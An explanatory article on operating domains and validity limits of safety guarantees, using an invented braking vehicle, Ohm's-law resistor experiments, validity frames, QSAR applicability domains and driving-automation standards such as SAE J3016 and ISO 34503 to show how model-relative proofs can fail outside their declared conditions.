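# Operating domains and validity limits of AI safety guarantees

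## What is an operating domain, and what does it do to a safety guarantee?

An operating domain is the declared set of conditions under which someone claims that a system is safe. The claim for a driverless shuttle might cover only one campus, in daylight, at low speed. Engineers attach a domain to a safety guarantee because they usually establish safety in a model of the world, and a model that is accurate in some conditions can be badly wrong in others. The practice is well developed in automated driving, where the domain is called the operational design domain (ODD), and researchers who want mathematical guarantees for AI systems have borrowed the term.

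One vehicle can serve as the example throughout; all its figures are invented for illustration. Its engineers have proved that on a dry road, at up to 72 km/h, it never hits a stationary obstacle. Its sensors pick up any obstacle 50 metres ahead, the brakes engage half a second later, and the vehicle then loses 7 metres per second of speed every second. The distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v² / 2a

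where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. At 72 km/h, which is 20 metres per second, that gives 10 metres travelled during the delay and 28.6 metres under braking. The vehicle stops after 38.6 metres, with more than 11 to spare.

### The three components of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives general names to the parts of such a proof. Its Definition 3.1 describes a system with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings, here the braking equation with its figures for sensor range, delay and deceleration. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, here that the gap to the obstacle never shrinks to zero. The verifier is whatever provides assurance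 that the system meets the specification in the world model. A few lines of algebra are enough for the vehicle, but a realistic system would need software that searches for proofs or computes bounds.

The definition also sets standards for each component. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must produce a quantitative result, which may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation increases. The world model should cover every future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little.

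The world model is the part most likely to be wrong, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that without one, a verifier can only check relations between inputs and outputs. It could confirm that the controller orders full braking whenever the camera reports an obstacle. It could not confirm that the vehicle then stops in time, because that depends on tyres and road surfaces, which a verifier can't learn about by inspecting the controller.

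The result is a model-relative guarantee, which holds in the world model but holds in the real world only so far as the model is accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the designers' assumptions set out in a world model "may hold only part of the time". They therefore require the designers to represent the domain in which each piece of the model applies, along with their uncertainty about it, and they want the relevant parts of the model to be open to audit or run-time monitoring. In their driving example, runtime monitors check during operation whether the assumptions about the operational design domain (ODD) still hold, and trigger a backup action, if possible before the assumptions fail. The backup system has its own smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions, so one vehicle can have several guarantees, each with its own domain.

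Their most ambitious proposal, world models verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics, also needs an operating domain. Current physical theories are accurate only within certain limits, so the safety specification includes a requirement that nothing move the system beyond those limits, which engineers have to prove along with the rest of the specification.

Relying on test evidence instead of proof does not remove the problem. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, a million miles of driving without an intervention supports a claim about the failure rate only for the same operating domain. If human drivers get used to automated vehicles and begin to drive more aggressively around them, the test record no longer represents current driving conditions.

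### The operational design domain

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, first issued J3016, its classification of driving automation, in January 2014. That edition relied heavily on the term "driving mode", meaning a type of driving with characteristic demands, such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. The September 2016 revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), made "operational design domain" (ODD) the preferred term for many of those uses. A driving mode describes the driving to be done but not the weather, time of day or place, all of which the 2016 text allows an ODD to restrict.

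Driving modes had dropped out of the definition by the time of SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system or feature "is specifically designed to function". It can include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and it can require that certain traffic or road characteristics be present or absent. One of the examples is a vehicle that operates only within a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. According to SAE International, a feature has a single ODD, however many variables it includes, and works as designed only when every variable meets its criterion. The example vehicle is therefore outside its domain at night, even if it is on the base and travelling at 20 mph.

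ISO 34503, a standard for specifying an ODD (ISO, 2023), uses much the same definition, and its conditions include both static and dynamic attributes of the surroundings.

The ODD also distinguishes the upper levels of driving automation. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving inside its ODD, but a human must be ready to respond to a takeover request. At Level 4, the system also handles the fallback. If it cannot continue driving, it can bring the vehicle to a stable stopped state, called a minimal risk condition, without human help. Both levels are tied to an ODD, while SAE International calls Level 5 unconditional, with no restrictions by design on weather, time of day or geography.

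Even the "unconditional" operation of Level 5 has a limit, set by human driving ability instead of a list of conditions. ISO describes the Level 5 domain as unlimited, with operation possible everywhere. But J3016 only requires the vehicle to be able to drive anywhere in its region of the world, on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. White-out snow, flooded roads and glare ice fall outside that requirement, and a Level 5 vehicle would pull over and wait.

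A driving system's automation level alone is a poor guide to how capable it is. SAE International points out that people movers and airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, because they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers. A Level 3 system that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. An accurate description of a feature must give both its level and its operational design domain.

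### Where the system will actually go

An ODD belongs to a system. The conditions in the place where someone intends to use the system are called the target operational domain. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines this domain as the real-world conditions that an automated driving system may experience during its deployment, and notes that some of them may lie outside the ODD.

The relationship between the target domain and the ODD is less settled than their definitions suggest. Within one short clause, ISO says that the target domain will often be a superset of the ODD, and then that the ODD can generally be expected to be a superset of the target domain. These statements are compatible if the first describes what happens and the second what should happen. A city council buying a shuttle service can require every bidder's ODD to cover the target domain. ISO acknowledges that in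 practice no ODD definition covers everything that occurs at a real site, so it calls for fallback manoeuvres at the ODD's boundary. If the site includes conditions outside the ODD, the system needs further measures to reduce the risk.

ISO uses the term "current operational domain" for the actual conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

### The guarantee as a conditional

With these terms the guarantee can take its proper form. Write D for the declared operating domain, c for a particular combination of conditions, M(c) for the system running in the world model under those conditions, and φ for the safety specification. What the engineers have proved is

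for every c in D: M(c) meets φ

For the example vehicle, D contains every combination of a dry road and a speed of at most 72 km/h. The statement is only about the model, not about any real road.

Extending the guarantee from the model to the real road requires a second set, the validity envelope V, which contains the conditions under which the world model is accurate enough for the guarantee to hold. For a safety proof, "accurate enough" means that whenever the system meets φ in the model, it also meets φ in the world. The model need not be right about everything, or even very close. The example vehicle has 50 metres to stop and travels 10 of them before the brakes engage, which leaves 40. From 72 km/h, it can stop in 40 metres if it decelerates at 5 metres per second squared or more. The engineers assumed 7, so the actual deceleration could be more than a quarter lower and the proof's conclusion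 about collisions would still be correct.

Suppose conditions c occur in the world and belong to D. The proof covers everything in D, so the system meets φ in the model under c. If D lies inside V, then c also belongs to V, and the system also meets φ in the world. This argument requires both that D lie inside V and that the conditions that actually occur lie inside D.

On a single trip less would be enough. If the conditions happen to lie in both D and V, the vehicle is safe that day, whatever faults D has elsewhere. But V is not written down anywhere. It is a fact about the model and the world, which engineers can investigate and estimate but cannot look up. D is a document. A driver, an operator or a piece of software can compare the conditions outside with D, and all of them rely on somebody having established beforehand that D lies inside V. (Scientific modellers have tried to put that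 knowledge in writing too, in records called validity frames.)

The standards sometimes conflate D and V. ISO's scope section describes the ODD as the conditions within which a system is designed to function, but the introduction to the same document describes it as the conditions within which the system "can perform" the driving task safely. Designers decide which conditions to design for, but whether the system can drive safely in them is a question of fact. A footnote in SAE International's text says that a manufacturer may set an ODD partly for business reasons, such as revenue potential or risk management. Those reasons can make D smaller than the technology would allow, and could presumably also lead a manufacturer to make it larger.

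### Two ways to lose the guarantee

The table shows the example vehicle on four surfaces, each time travelling at 72 km/h when an obstacle appears 50 metres ahead. The decelerations are again invented.

| Surface | Real deceleration (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) | In D? | In V? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 7 | 38.6 | Yes | Yes | Stops, as proved |
| Dry loose gravel | 4 | 60.0 | Yes | No | Hits the obstacle |
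| Damp asphalt | 5.5 | 46.4 | No | Yes | Stops, without a guarantee |
| Asphalt in heavy rain | 3.5 | 67.1 | No | No | Hits the obstacle |

The declared domain D is too wide because it includes gravel roads. On dry gravel, with the speed within the limit, every declared condition holds, yet the vehicle still hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h. The proof is correct, but the engineers wrote "dry" when the braking figure in their model depended on dry asphalt. In *Defining the operating environment*, University of York guidance for developers of autonomous vehicles, Hawkins warns that a condition missing from the operational design domain (ODD) may never enter the assurance process, so the hazard comes as a surprise.

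The fault also affects only some driving on gravel. By the stopping equation, a vehicle decelerating at 4 m/s² stops within 50 metres from any speed up to about 65 km/h, so only gravel driving between 65 and 72 km/h lies in D and outside V. A test programme that drove the gravel tracks only at 60 km/h would miss the fault.

The engineers can remove gravel from D, keep it with a lower speed limit, or make the model more pessimistic by letting the deceleration take any value from 4 upwards. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this last approach, called nondeterminism, for parts of the world too complex to predict, especially human behaviour. The model specifies a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check the specification against each of them. V now includes gravel, but the proof holds only up to 65 km/h, so the vehicle is less useful because it has to drive more slowly on good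 asphalt as well.

Heavy rain causes a different problem, called a domain exit. D correctly excludes wet roads, so the vehicle is now outside D. A domain exit occurs as soon as conditions fall outside D, whether or not any onboard system detects the change. If the vehicle continues at 72 km/h, it hits the obstacle at about 39 km/h. The proof is still valid because it never covered rain. In a town where it rains, anyone who had compared D with the target operational domain could have predicted such an exit.

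A vehicle can leave its operating domain without having an accident. On damp asphalt, which is outside the domain, the vehicle still stops with 3.6 metres to spare, but the engineers are not entitled to claim in advance that it will.

The two failures differ most in what can be done about them during operation. Rain is detectable, at least in principle, because D includes a condition on wetness, which a sensor can measure. On the gravel, a runtime monitor that checks the declared conditions would show all of them satisfied until the impact. Hawkins asks developers to demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, by handing over to a human or by reaching a minimal risk condition. Detection and the safe state address the rain failure, but only the demonstration of safety within the conditions can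 catch the gravel failure, and it has to do so before deployment. Where that demonstration falls short, he advises restricting the conditions further.

Practice is also looser than the conditional about what counts as leaving the domain. SAE International notes that some conditions change quickly on the road and that a transient change is not necessarily an ODD exit; the driving system determines when the change calls for fallback. In one SAE example, a Level 3 feature that requires visible lane lines keeps driving through a short stretch where they are obscured, using its map and the vehicle ahead, and asks the human to take over only when a longer obscured stretch follows. That is sensible engineering, but if D requires visible lane lines, the guarantee does not cover the short stretch. To cover it, the engineers would have to allow brief gaps in D, specify how long a gap may last, and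 prove the specification again with the gaps in the model.

### Errors inside the domain

So far V has had a sharp boundary, with the model either accurate enough or not. Often we can say only that the model is probably right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to weaken the guarantee to account for this uncertainty. Suppose the specification covers n steps of operation, and we have reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

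The discount adds up quickly. For example, if a model is wrong once in a million steps and a vehicle takes ten steps a second, the lower bound falls to about 90 per cent after 100,000 steps, or less than three hours of driving. The true figure may be much better, since many errors in the model will do no harm. But a proof with no gaps may still give only fairly weak assurance over a few hours of driving.

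The estimate of ε also has an operating domain. If engineers estimate it on dry asphalt, it doesn't apply in rain, where the braking figure is wrong at every step. The formula allows for scattered errors within D, but it doesn't replace the requirement that the vehicle stay within D.

One objection to this approach is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough, even within a carefully limited domain. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Finally, they argue that every strategy for making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit.

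The last reply seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer a written domain to an unwritten one. But it does not settle how much any particular guarantee is worth. The engineers of the example vehicle wrote that the road would be dry, which did not rule out dry gravel.

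## How do scientists state where a model is valid?

The example vehicle hit the obstacle on gravel because nobody had recorded the conditions in which its braking figure was accurate. Researchers in modelling and simulation have studied how to record such conditions since the 1970s, when Bernard Zeigler introduced the experimental frame. It specifies the conditions under which someone observes a system or experiments with it. *Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication* (Uhrmacher, Frazier and colleagues, 2023) describes its three parts. A generator produces the inputs, a transducer analyses the outputs (for instance, by computing summary statistics), and an acceptor checks whether the run met the experimental conditions.

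In a braking test, the generator would place an obstacle 50 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at a set speed. The transducer would compute the gap left when the vehicle stops, and the acceptor would reject any run on a wet road. Engineers could apply the same frame to the real vehicle and to the braking equation, and so compare their results under the same conditions. But the frame only defines the experiment, so a modeller can specify it perfectly without knowing whether the equation and the vehicle agree.

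### What a validity frame records

Scientists can state where a model is valid by giving its validity frame. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames* (Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the set of contexts in which the model can replace the real system for questions about stated properties. Joachim Denil, Hans Vangheluwe, Bert Van Acker and others, many of them at the University of Antwerp, have developed the idea over the past decade.

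The frame lists those properties of interest first, because the modeller makes no claim about anything else. It then lists the influencing factors, which are features of the environment that the model doesn't control but that can change its behaviour or accuracy. The taxonomies of driving conditions are long lists of such factors. A distance measure specifies how to compare the model's results with the system's, and a threshold sets the largest acceptable distance. The range of validity is the set of conditions in which the distance stays within the threshold. The table fills in these entries for a real electrical resistor, described below, and for the example vehicle, whose figures are again invented.

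| Entry | Resistor | Example vehicle at 72 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Property of interest | Relation between voltage and current | Stopping distance |
| Influencing factors | Air temperature, signal frequency | Road surface, wetness |
| Distance measure | Gap between measured and simulated current | Metres travelled beyond the predicted stopping point |
| Threshold | 0.001 A | 11.4 m |
| Range of validity | 0 to 48.1 V at 50 °C | Surfaces that allow at least 5 m/s² of deceleration |

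A complete frame also stores the validation experiments and the procedure for comparing them, so others can repeat the work. Mittal and colleagues recommend also recording the conditions in which the model failed, which they call its invalidity frame.

In *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024) put much the same information in the form of a contract, with the operating conditions as the assumption and the model's accuracy as the guarantee. A simulation model suits a test of a driving system if its assumption covers all the conditions in the test and it is at least as accurate as the test requires. This applies the requirement that D lie inside V to a simulation instead of a road.

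### The resistor, step by step

Van Mierlo, Oakes and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Validity Frames in Practice*, built a frame for the simplest model of a resistor, a version of Ohm's law:

V = R(1 + α(T − T₀))I

Here V is the voltage, I the current and R the nominal resistance, 250 ohms at the reference temperature T₀. The coefficient α describes how resistance changes with temperature. In the model, the resistor's temperature T equals that of the surrounding air. A real resistor heats up as current flows through it, so its resistance rises and the current falls below the prediction.

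To find out where this starts to matter, they connected a single resistor to a direct-current source, held the air at 50 °C, and measured the current at different voltages. They then used the model to simulate an equivalent circuit, sweeping the voltage from 0 to 100 V. The measurements almost follow the model's straight line at low voltages but bend away from it at higher ones. With a tolerance of 0.001 A, the model is valid from 0 to 48.1 V. The current at that upper limit is roughly 0.19 A, so the tolerance is about half a per cent of the current.

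The limit of 48.1 V holds only at an air temperature of 50 °C. Van Mierlo and colleagues repeated the procedure at other temperatures and got different limits. The limit also depends on frequency, because a real resistor has slight capacitance and inductance that Ohm's law leaves out. The highest valid voltage drops quickly as the frequency rises towards 10 MHz.

They then showed what happens when a designer ignores these limits. The task was to design a high-pass filter, a circuit that lets through signals above a certain frequency, here about 460 Hz. It had to work with sources of up to 100 V and 1 MHz, in air between 20 and 50 °C. An automated search combined one resistor, one capacitor and one inductor, using the simplest model of each, and the simulation predicted a nearly perfect filter. The circuit they built behaved quite differently. The current through the resistor was too high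 for its model, and the frequencies were also outside the model's range.

A designer in this position can add components until each one stays within its model's range, or replace the simple models with more detailed ones that have wider ranges. The revised filter had more components, and its simulation used detailed resistor models. This time the measurements were close to the simulation.

### How the threshold and the question change the range

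Van Mierlo and colleagues give the resistor's tolerance as 0.1 A in one sentence and 0.001 A in another. Only the smaller figure fits their result. The errors they plot stay below 0.02 A up to 100 V, so with a tolerance of 0.1 A the model would be valid over the whole tested range. Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold, to 0.001 A, excludes more than half of that range.

In a rough calculation where self-heating is the only source of error and the temperature rise is proportional to the electrical power, the error in the current grows with the cube of the voltage, because power grows with the square of the voltage and the current also grows with the voltage. To make the error ten times smaller, the designer has to divide the voltage by the cube root of ten, about 2.15, which lowers the limit from 48.1 V to about 22 V.

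The example vehicle shows the same effect. On damp asphalt it travels 7.8 metres further than the model predicts, which is within the threshold of 11.4 metres. If the engineers wanted a margin and set the threshold at 5 metres, damp asphalt would fall outside the range of validity, even though the vehicle and the equation had not changed.

The choice of distance measure matters too. Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, describe several, including the root mean square error between N predictions pᵢ and measurements mᵢ:

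RMSE = √((1/N) Σ(pᵢ − mᵢ)²)

Suppose a model predicts a vehicle's stopping distance exactly in 99 braking tests and is wrong by 10 metres in the hundredth. The root mean square error is 1 metre, while the maximum error is 10 metres. An average error may be good enough for estimating brake wear, but a proof that the vehicle never hits an obstacle needs a bound on the maximum error.

Finally, a model's range of validity depends on the question it is used to answer. Mertens and Denil quote the Society for Computer Simulation's definition of validation, which ties a model's accuracy to both a domain of applicability and an intended use. If either changes, the model needs to be validated again. An error of 7.8 metres on damp asphalt is harmless for predicting whether the vehicle hits an obstacle 50 metres away, but unacceptable for predicting whether a shuttle stops with its doors at the platform.

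Batič, Hoff and colleagues (2013), in *Negative Improvements, Relative Validity and Elusive Goodness*, tested Geant4, a particle physics program that simulates particles passing through matter, against laboratory measurements of the energy that electrons deposit. One set of experiments used a thin detector to measure the energy at different depths, and another measured the total energy in a large block. The simulations used identical physics settings for both sets, but the share of test cases in which they were statistically compatible with the measurements differed. A simulation can get the energy at each depth wrong and still get the total about right.

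### Choosing a model by the decision it leads to

Engineers can use validity frames while a system is running. In *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames* (2023), Biglari and Denil describe a simulated car that predicts the positions of other cars to decide whether to change lanes. One model uses each car's position x₀, speed v and acceleration a:

x(t) = x₀ + vt + ½at²

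A model that drops the acceleration term needs less computation. For a car braking at 2 m/s², dropping it shifts the predicted position by 9 metres after three seconds, which may matter, depending on how far away the car is. Both models assume that the other cars stay in their lanes. A model that simulates every car's lane changes needs much more computation.

The influencing factor is whether another car is signalling. If none is, the simple models are valid and the simulated car overtakes. If one is, only the model that needs more computation is valid, and the simulated car stays in its lane. Biglari and Denil arrange the models in a decision tree before the car sets off, so that choosing one on the road takes little computation. They argue that simpler models save computing time but don't report how much. They also take the frames and the models' validity as given, and mention that a fuller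 frame could also include traffic, road and weather conditions.

In later work the same researchers looked for a way to find the valid region when no frame exists. Biglari and Denil (2025), in *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)*, stop asking how far a model's predictions are from the truth and ask whether they would change the decision. Let m_h be a detailed model that the engineers trust, m_s a simpler one, and q the rule that turns a prediction into a decision. For choices such as "change lanes" or "stay", the valid region is

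{x in F : q(m_h(x)) = q(m_s(x))}

where F is the set of feasible conditions. When the decision is a number, such as a target speed, the two results only have to agree within a tolerance.

Repeated halving can find the edge of the region where a simple model leads to the same decision as a detailed one. The search starts with one point where the decisions match and one where they don't, tests the midpoint, and keeps halving the interval. On a 200-metre stretch, this locates an edge to within a metre in eight comparisons instead of up to 200. The test case was a three-lane road with six cars around the simulated one, and the search covered each car's position first, then its speed, then its acceleration. The resulting plot shows where the simple constant-acceleration model leads to the same lane-change decision as the detailed one.

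Biglari and Denil acknowledge that one case study isn't enough to generalise from. Their search also relies on the valid region being a single piece with no holes, and some of the region's shape comes from their assumptions, such as that the simple model remains valid for cars further away than the edge they found. They compare the simple model with another model, so if both assume the grip of dry asphalt, the models will agree on gravel even though both are wrong.

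Comparing decisions is still close to what a safety guarantee needs, since the validity envelope V also depends only on the model's "safe" classifications. But DOTechnique rejects the simple model whenever the two models' decisions differ, even if the simple model's decision is the more cautious one. A safety proof can still hold if the model makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily, as long as it never classifies a dangerous situation as safe.

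### What regulators ask for

Regulators who accept model predictions have had to settle these questions in practice. In chemical safety, companies can use a (quantitative) structure–activity relationship, or (Q)SAR, a model that predicts a property such as toxicity from a chemical's structure. In 2004, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on principles for judging such models. Tcheremenskaia's *OECD (Q)SAR Assessment Framework (QAF)* lists them: a defined endpoint, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, appropriate measures of fit and predictive power, and a mechanistic interpretation if possible.

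These models have an applicability domain because they are simplifications. According to the OECD, they can make reliable predictions only for certain types of chemical structure, physical and chemical properties, and mechanisms of action. A model built from data on alcohols may be useless for a compound that damages cells in a different way from alcohols.

A good model can still give a bad answer, according to training slides published by ASCCT, a society of toxicologists. The slides list four newer OECD principles for individual predictions: the input must be correct, the substance must be within the applicability domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the outcome must be fit for its purpose. Because reliability is a separate requirement, the OECD evidently doesn't treat being within the domain as sufficient.

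Medical device regulators start with what a model is used for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its approach in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), guidance for models based on physics or biological mechanisms. The guidance draws on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), and does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*.

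The central term is "context of use", which means the role and scope of a model in answering a particular question. A manufacturer might use a simulation of metal fatigue to choose which size of stent to test in the laboratory, or might submit the same simulation in place of the laboratory test. An error is more likely to reach a patient in the second case, so the manufacturer needs stronger evidence for the simulation. Lenz (2022), in a commentary on the draft guidance, quotes the FDA's complaint that manufacturers' submissions "often lack a clear rationale" for trusting a model in its context of use.

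The two practices emphasise different parts of a validity frame. An applicability domain mostly restricts the inputs, and assessors can check each new chemical against it. A context of use specifies the question and what depends on the answer. A safety guarantee needs both, since the example vehicle's braking model could fail on a gravel road or when someone uses the model to line up the vehicle's doors with a platform.

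In other fields, stating a model's domain is still only a recommendation. Hancock, Anton and colleagues (2026) reviewed published advice on sharing models of biological systems in *Making Models That Matter*. Some of this advice includes stating an applicability domain, but they found much less agreement on what makes a model reusable than on how to make it easy to find.

### Geometric tests and their blind spots

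To apply a domain automatically, modellers need a rule for deciding whether a new case belongs to it. According to the encyclopaedia article *Applicability domain*, no rule is universally accepted, but several are in common use. The simplest is a bounding box, which accepts a case if each of its variables lies within the range seen in the training data. A convex hull is tighter because it's the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data points.

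Suppose engineers tested the example vehicle on asphalt at 30 to 72 km/h and on gravel at 30 to 60 km/h. Gravel at 70 km/h lies inside the bounding box, because they tested both gravel and speeds above 70 km/h. But they never tested the two together, and the vehicle would hit the obstacle. If they plot each test by speed and deceleration, the convex hull excludes this case, because it extends only to 60 km/h at gravel's deceleration.

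Other rules measure how far a case is from the bulk of the data. For regression models, a common choice is leverage:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Each row of the matrix X describes one training case, and x describes the new one. High leverage means the new case is unusual compared with the training data, taking into account how the variables vary together. Modellers often set the warning level at three times the average leverage in the training data.

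All of these rules can accept a case that the model predicts badly. Suppose the training chemicals form a ring when their two measured properties are plotted, with nothing in the middle. A new chemical at the centre is inside both the bounding box and the convex hull. Leverage measures distance from the average, which here is the centre, so in an ordinary regression with a constant term the new chemical has the lowest possible leverage, and therefore the best score, even though no training data is nearby. A rule based on the density of the data would catch this case.

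Having many similar chemicals in the training data doesn't help if the model leaves out a variable that matters. Two mirror-image forms of a molecule can affect the body differently, but a description based only on which atoms are bonded to which is the same for both, so a model that uses it must give both the same prediction. *Rethinking the applicability domain analysis in QSAR models* reports that predictions and experiments often disagree despite the OECD principles, and names estimating the applicability domain as one of the hardest principles to apply.

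### The gaps between tests

A sceptic could object that experimenters test only a finite number of points, but every frame also covers the infinitely many conditions in between.

Mittal and colleagues call the set of all conditions in which a model is valid its abstract validity frame, which nobody can test in full. Engineers instead use an inferred frame, estimated from the tested points and knowledge of the field. In one experiment, Mittal and colleagues compared a resistor with two models at five temperatures, using a threshold of 0.1 ohms. The model with constant resistance passed at every temperature except the highest, 180 °C, so they inferred that it was valid from 31 to 144 °C, the lowest and highest temperatures at which it passed. The model that included temperature passed all five tests, so its inferred range was 31 to 180 °C.

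The measurements alone don't show that the constant model is valid throughout the range between 31 and 144 °C, but combining them with knowledge of the physics can. If the true resistance changes linearly with temperature, the model's error grows steadily on either side of the temperature where it is exact. The error between any two test temperatures then can't exceed the larger of the errors measured at those two temperatures, so a model that passes at both also passes everywhere between them.

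Where the exact law is unknown, a limit on how fast the error can change may do. If two tests are a distance h apart and give errors e₁ and e₂, and the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the error between them is at most

(e₁ + e₂ + Lh) / 2

In a made-up example, two tests 40 degrees apart find errors of 0.04 and 0.06 ohms. If the error changes by at most 0.002 ohms per degree, it can't exceed 0.09 ohms anywhere between the tests, so the model stays within the threshold of 0.1 ohms. If the error can change by up to 0.003 ohms per degree, the bound rises to 0.11 ohms and the engineers need another test in between.

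L is hard to justify. A structure that vibrates harmlessly at 10 and 20 hertz may have a resonance at 15 that the two tests don't reveal. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of factors. Testing ten values of one factor takes ten tests, but testing every combination of ten values of six factors takes a million.

Knowing which changes make conditions worse can save much of that work. Biglari and Denil describe braking tests on a heavy machine from earlier work by Cederbladh and colleagues. The machine could not brake safely at 15,220 kg on a 19-degree slope, so heavier machines on steeper slopes will fail too. It braked safely at 22,330 kg on a 6-degree slope, so lighter machines on gentler slopes will also brake safely. Each test therefore covers a whole region, and because the reasoning is about the machine's safety directly, it doesn't depend on how accurate a simulation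 is between the tested points.

The method depends on knowing whether a change in conditions makes the outcome better or worse. *Reasonable Experiments in Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Cederbladh, Cleophas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a deliberately simplified formula for a braking train. As printed, the formula adds up the forces on the train without dividing by its mass, so it gives a heavier train a shorter stopping distance. With a fixed braking force, a heavier train needs more distance. Someone who relied on the printed formula could test a light train and wrongly conclude that every heavier one was safe.

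The objection therefore holds against a frame that consists only of test points, but it is much weaker when the modeller can defend a physical law, a limit on change or a direction of increasing difficulty. These assumptions belong in the frame along with the measurements, because the claim about the gaps depends on them. But they apply only to the factors the modeller has listed, and the example vehicle's engineers had left out the type of road surface.

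## Can a list of operating conditions be complete?

A checklist like the one in ISO 34503, the standard for writing an operational design domain (ODD), could have prevented the example vehicle's crash on gravel. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft that went out for a vote that year, has a heading for road surface, so engineers who worked through the headings would have had to decide whether the vehicle may drive on gravel. But a checklist only helps with conditions that its writers thought of.

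### How the standards organise conditions

ISO divides operating conditions into three groups. Scenery elements stay in one place, like roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements move, and they include the vehicle itself, so its top speed belongs in this group. BSI had used the same three groups in its 2020 specification, PAS 1883. Some things are awkward to place, such as a drawbridge, which opens and closes but counts as scenery under ISO's rule because its location doesn't change.

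Each group branches into attributes and sub-attributes, and whoever writes the domain chooses how detailed to be. Under ISO's rules, naming an attribute includes every sub-attribute the standard defines under it, so a manufacturer that writes "rainfall" has included cloudbursts. If its vehicle can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, the manufacturer has to write that limit into the domain.

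Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, condensed ISO's scheme into a short code for comparing vehicles. One of their examples is

US | ⋆ | H+ | NR | v3 | none

which describes a system for the United States, among any road users, on highways including slip roads and construction sites. It works by day and night and on wet roads, but not in ice, snow or fog, and it stays below 60 km/h with no further requirements. The code is short because each road type stands for whatever usually comes with it. A country road brings its usual surfaces, edges and signs, and Betz and colleagues drop wind and temperature altogether. That is fine for comparing products, but engineers who want to prove something about braking would have to put the surfaces back.

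For use by software, the standards association ASAM has a machine-readable format called OpenODD.

### Allowed unless excluded, or excluded unless allowed

A domain can list what is permitted and exclude everything else, or list what is forbidden and permit everything else. The table shows a short domain for the example vehicle in both forms.

| Group | Restrictive: excluded unless allowed | Permissive: allowed unless excluded |
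|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Asphalt streets in one town | No motorways, no tunnels |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight, dry road surface | No night driving, no rain, snow or fog |
| Dynamic elements | Cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians; own speed up to 72 km/h | No trams; own speed not above 72 km/h |

Gravel, a loose horse, and a street that is still flooded after the rain has stopped are all outside the restrictive domain but inside the permissive one. The flooded street is inside the permissive domain because that version excludes rain but doesn't mention flooding.

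The restrictive form is safer, but it makes the vehicle less useful. A short stretch of brick paving or a child on a scooter puts the vehicle outside its domain, even if the vehicle could have handled both. A developer who wants fewer interruptions has to find such cases, gather evidence for each and add them to the list.

ISO's format also has conditional statements. One sample statement allows a vehicle to drive at up to 70 km/h without rain but only 40 km/h in rain. The engineers of the example vehicle could write a similar rule. On asphalt in heavy rain, the vehicle brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared and stops from 50 km/h in 34.5 metres. They could therefore allow it to drive at up to 50 km/h in those conditions if the sensors still reach 50 metres.

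Even a restrictive domain excludes by default only along the attributes it names. Let x₁ to x_k be the listed attributes, A₁ to A_k their permitted values, and y everything about the world that nobody listed. The domain is

D = {(x, y) : x₁ in A₁, …, x_k in A_k}

and it contains no condition on y. A thin layer of builder's sand on dry asphalt, in daylight, satisfies every entry in the restrictive column, although the vehicle may need much more distance to stop. The engineers could add "and nothing else unusual", but no sensor can measure that and no verifier can use it in a proof.

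Gaps in the list can also be ambiguous. ISO lets authors leave out attributes that are irrelevant to their vehicle, and how to interpret an omission depends on the format. If a domain has no entry for fog, the authors may have found that fog makes no difference, or they may never have considered it. Giving every attribute in the taxonomy an explicit value, even if it is "any", removes this doubt and takes little extra work.

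### Combinations outgrow testing

A vehicle can cope with two conditions separately but fail when they occur together. Suppose the engineers want the example vehicle to drive at 50 km/h by day and by night, in dry weather and in heavy rain. Rain lowers the deceleration to 3.5 metres per second squared, and darkness cuts the sensor range to 33 metres. These figures are invented.

| Conditions | Stopping distance (m) | Sensor range (m) | Result |
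|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 20.7 | 50 | Stops |
| Dry, night | 20.7 | 33 | Stops |
| Heavy rain, day | 34.5 | 50 | Stops |
| Heavy rain, night | 34.5 | 33 | Hits the obstacle |

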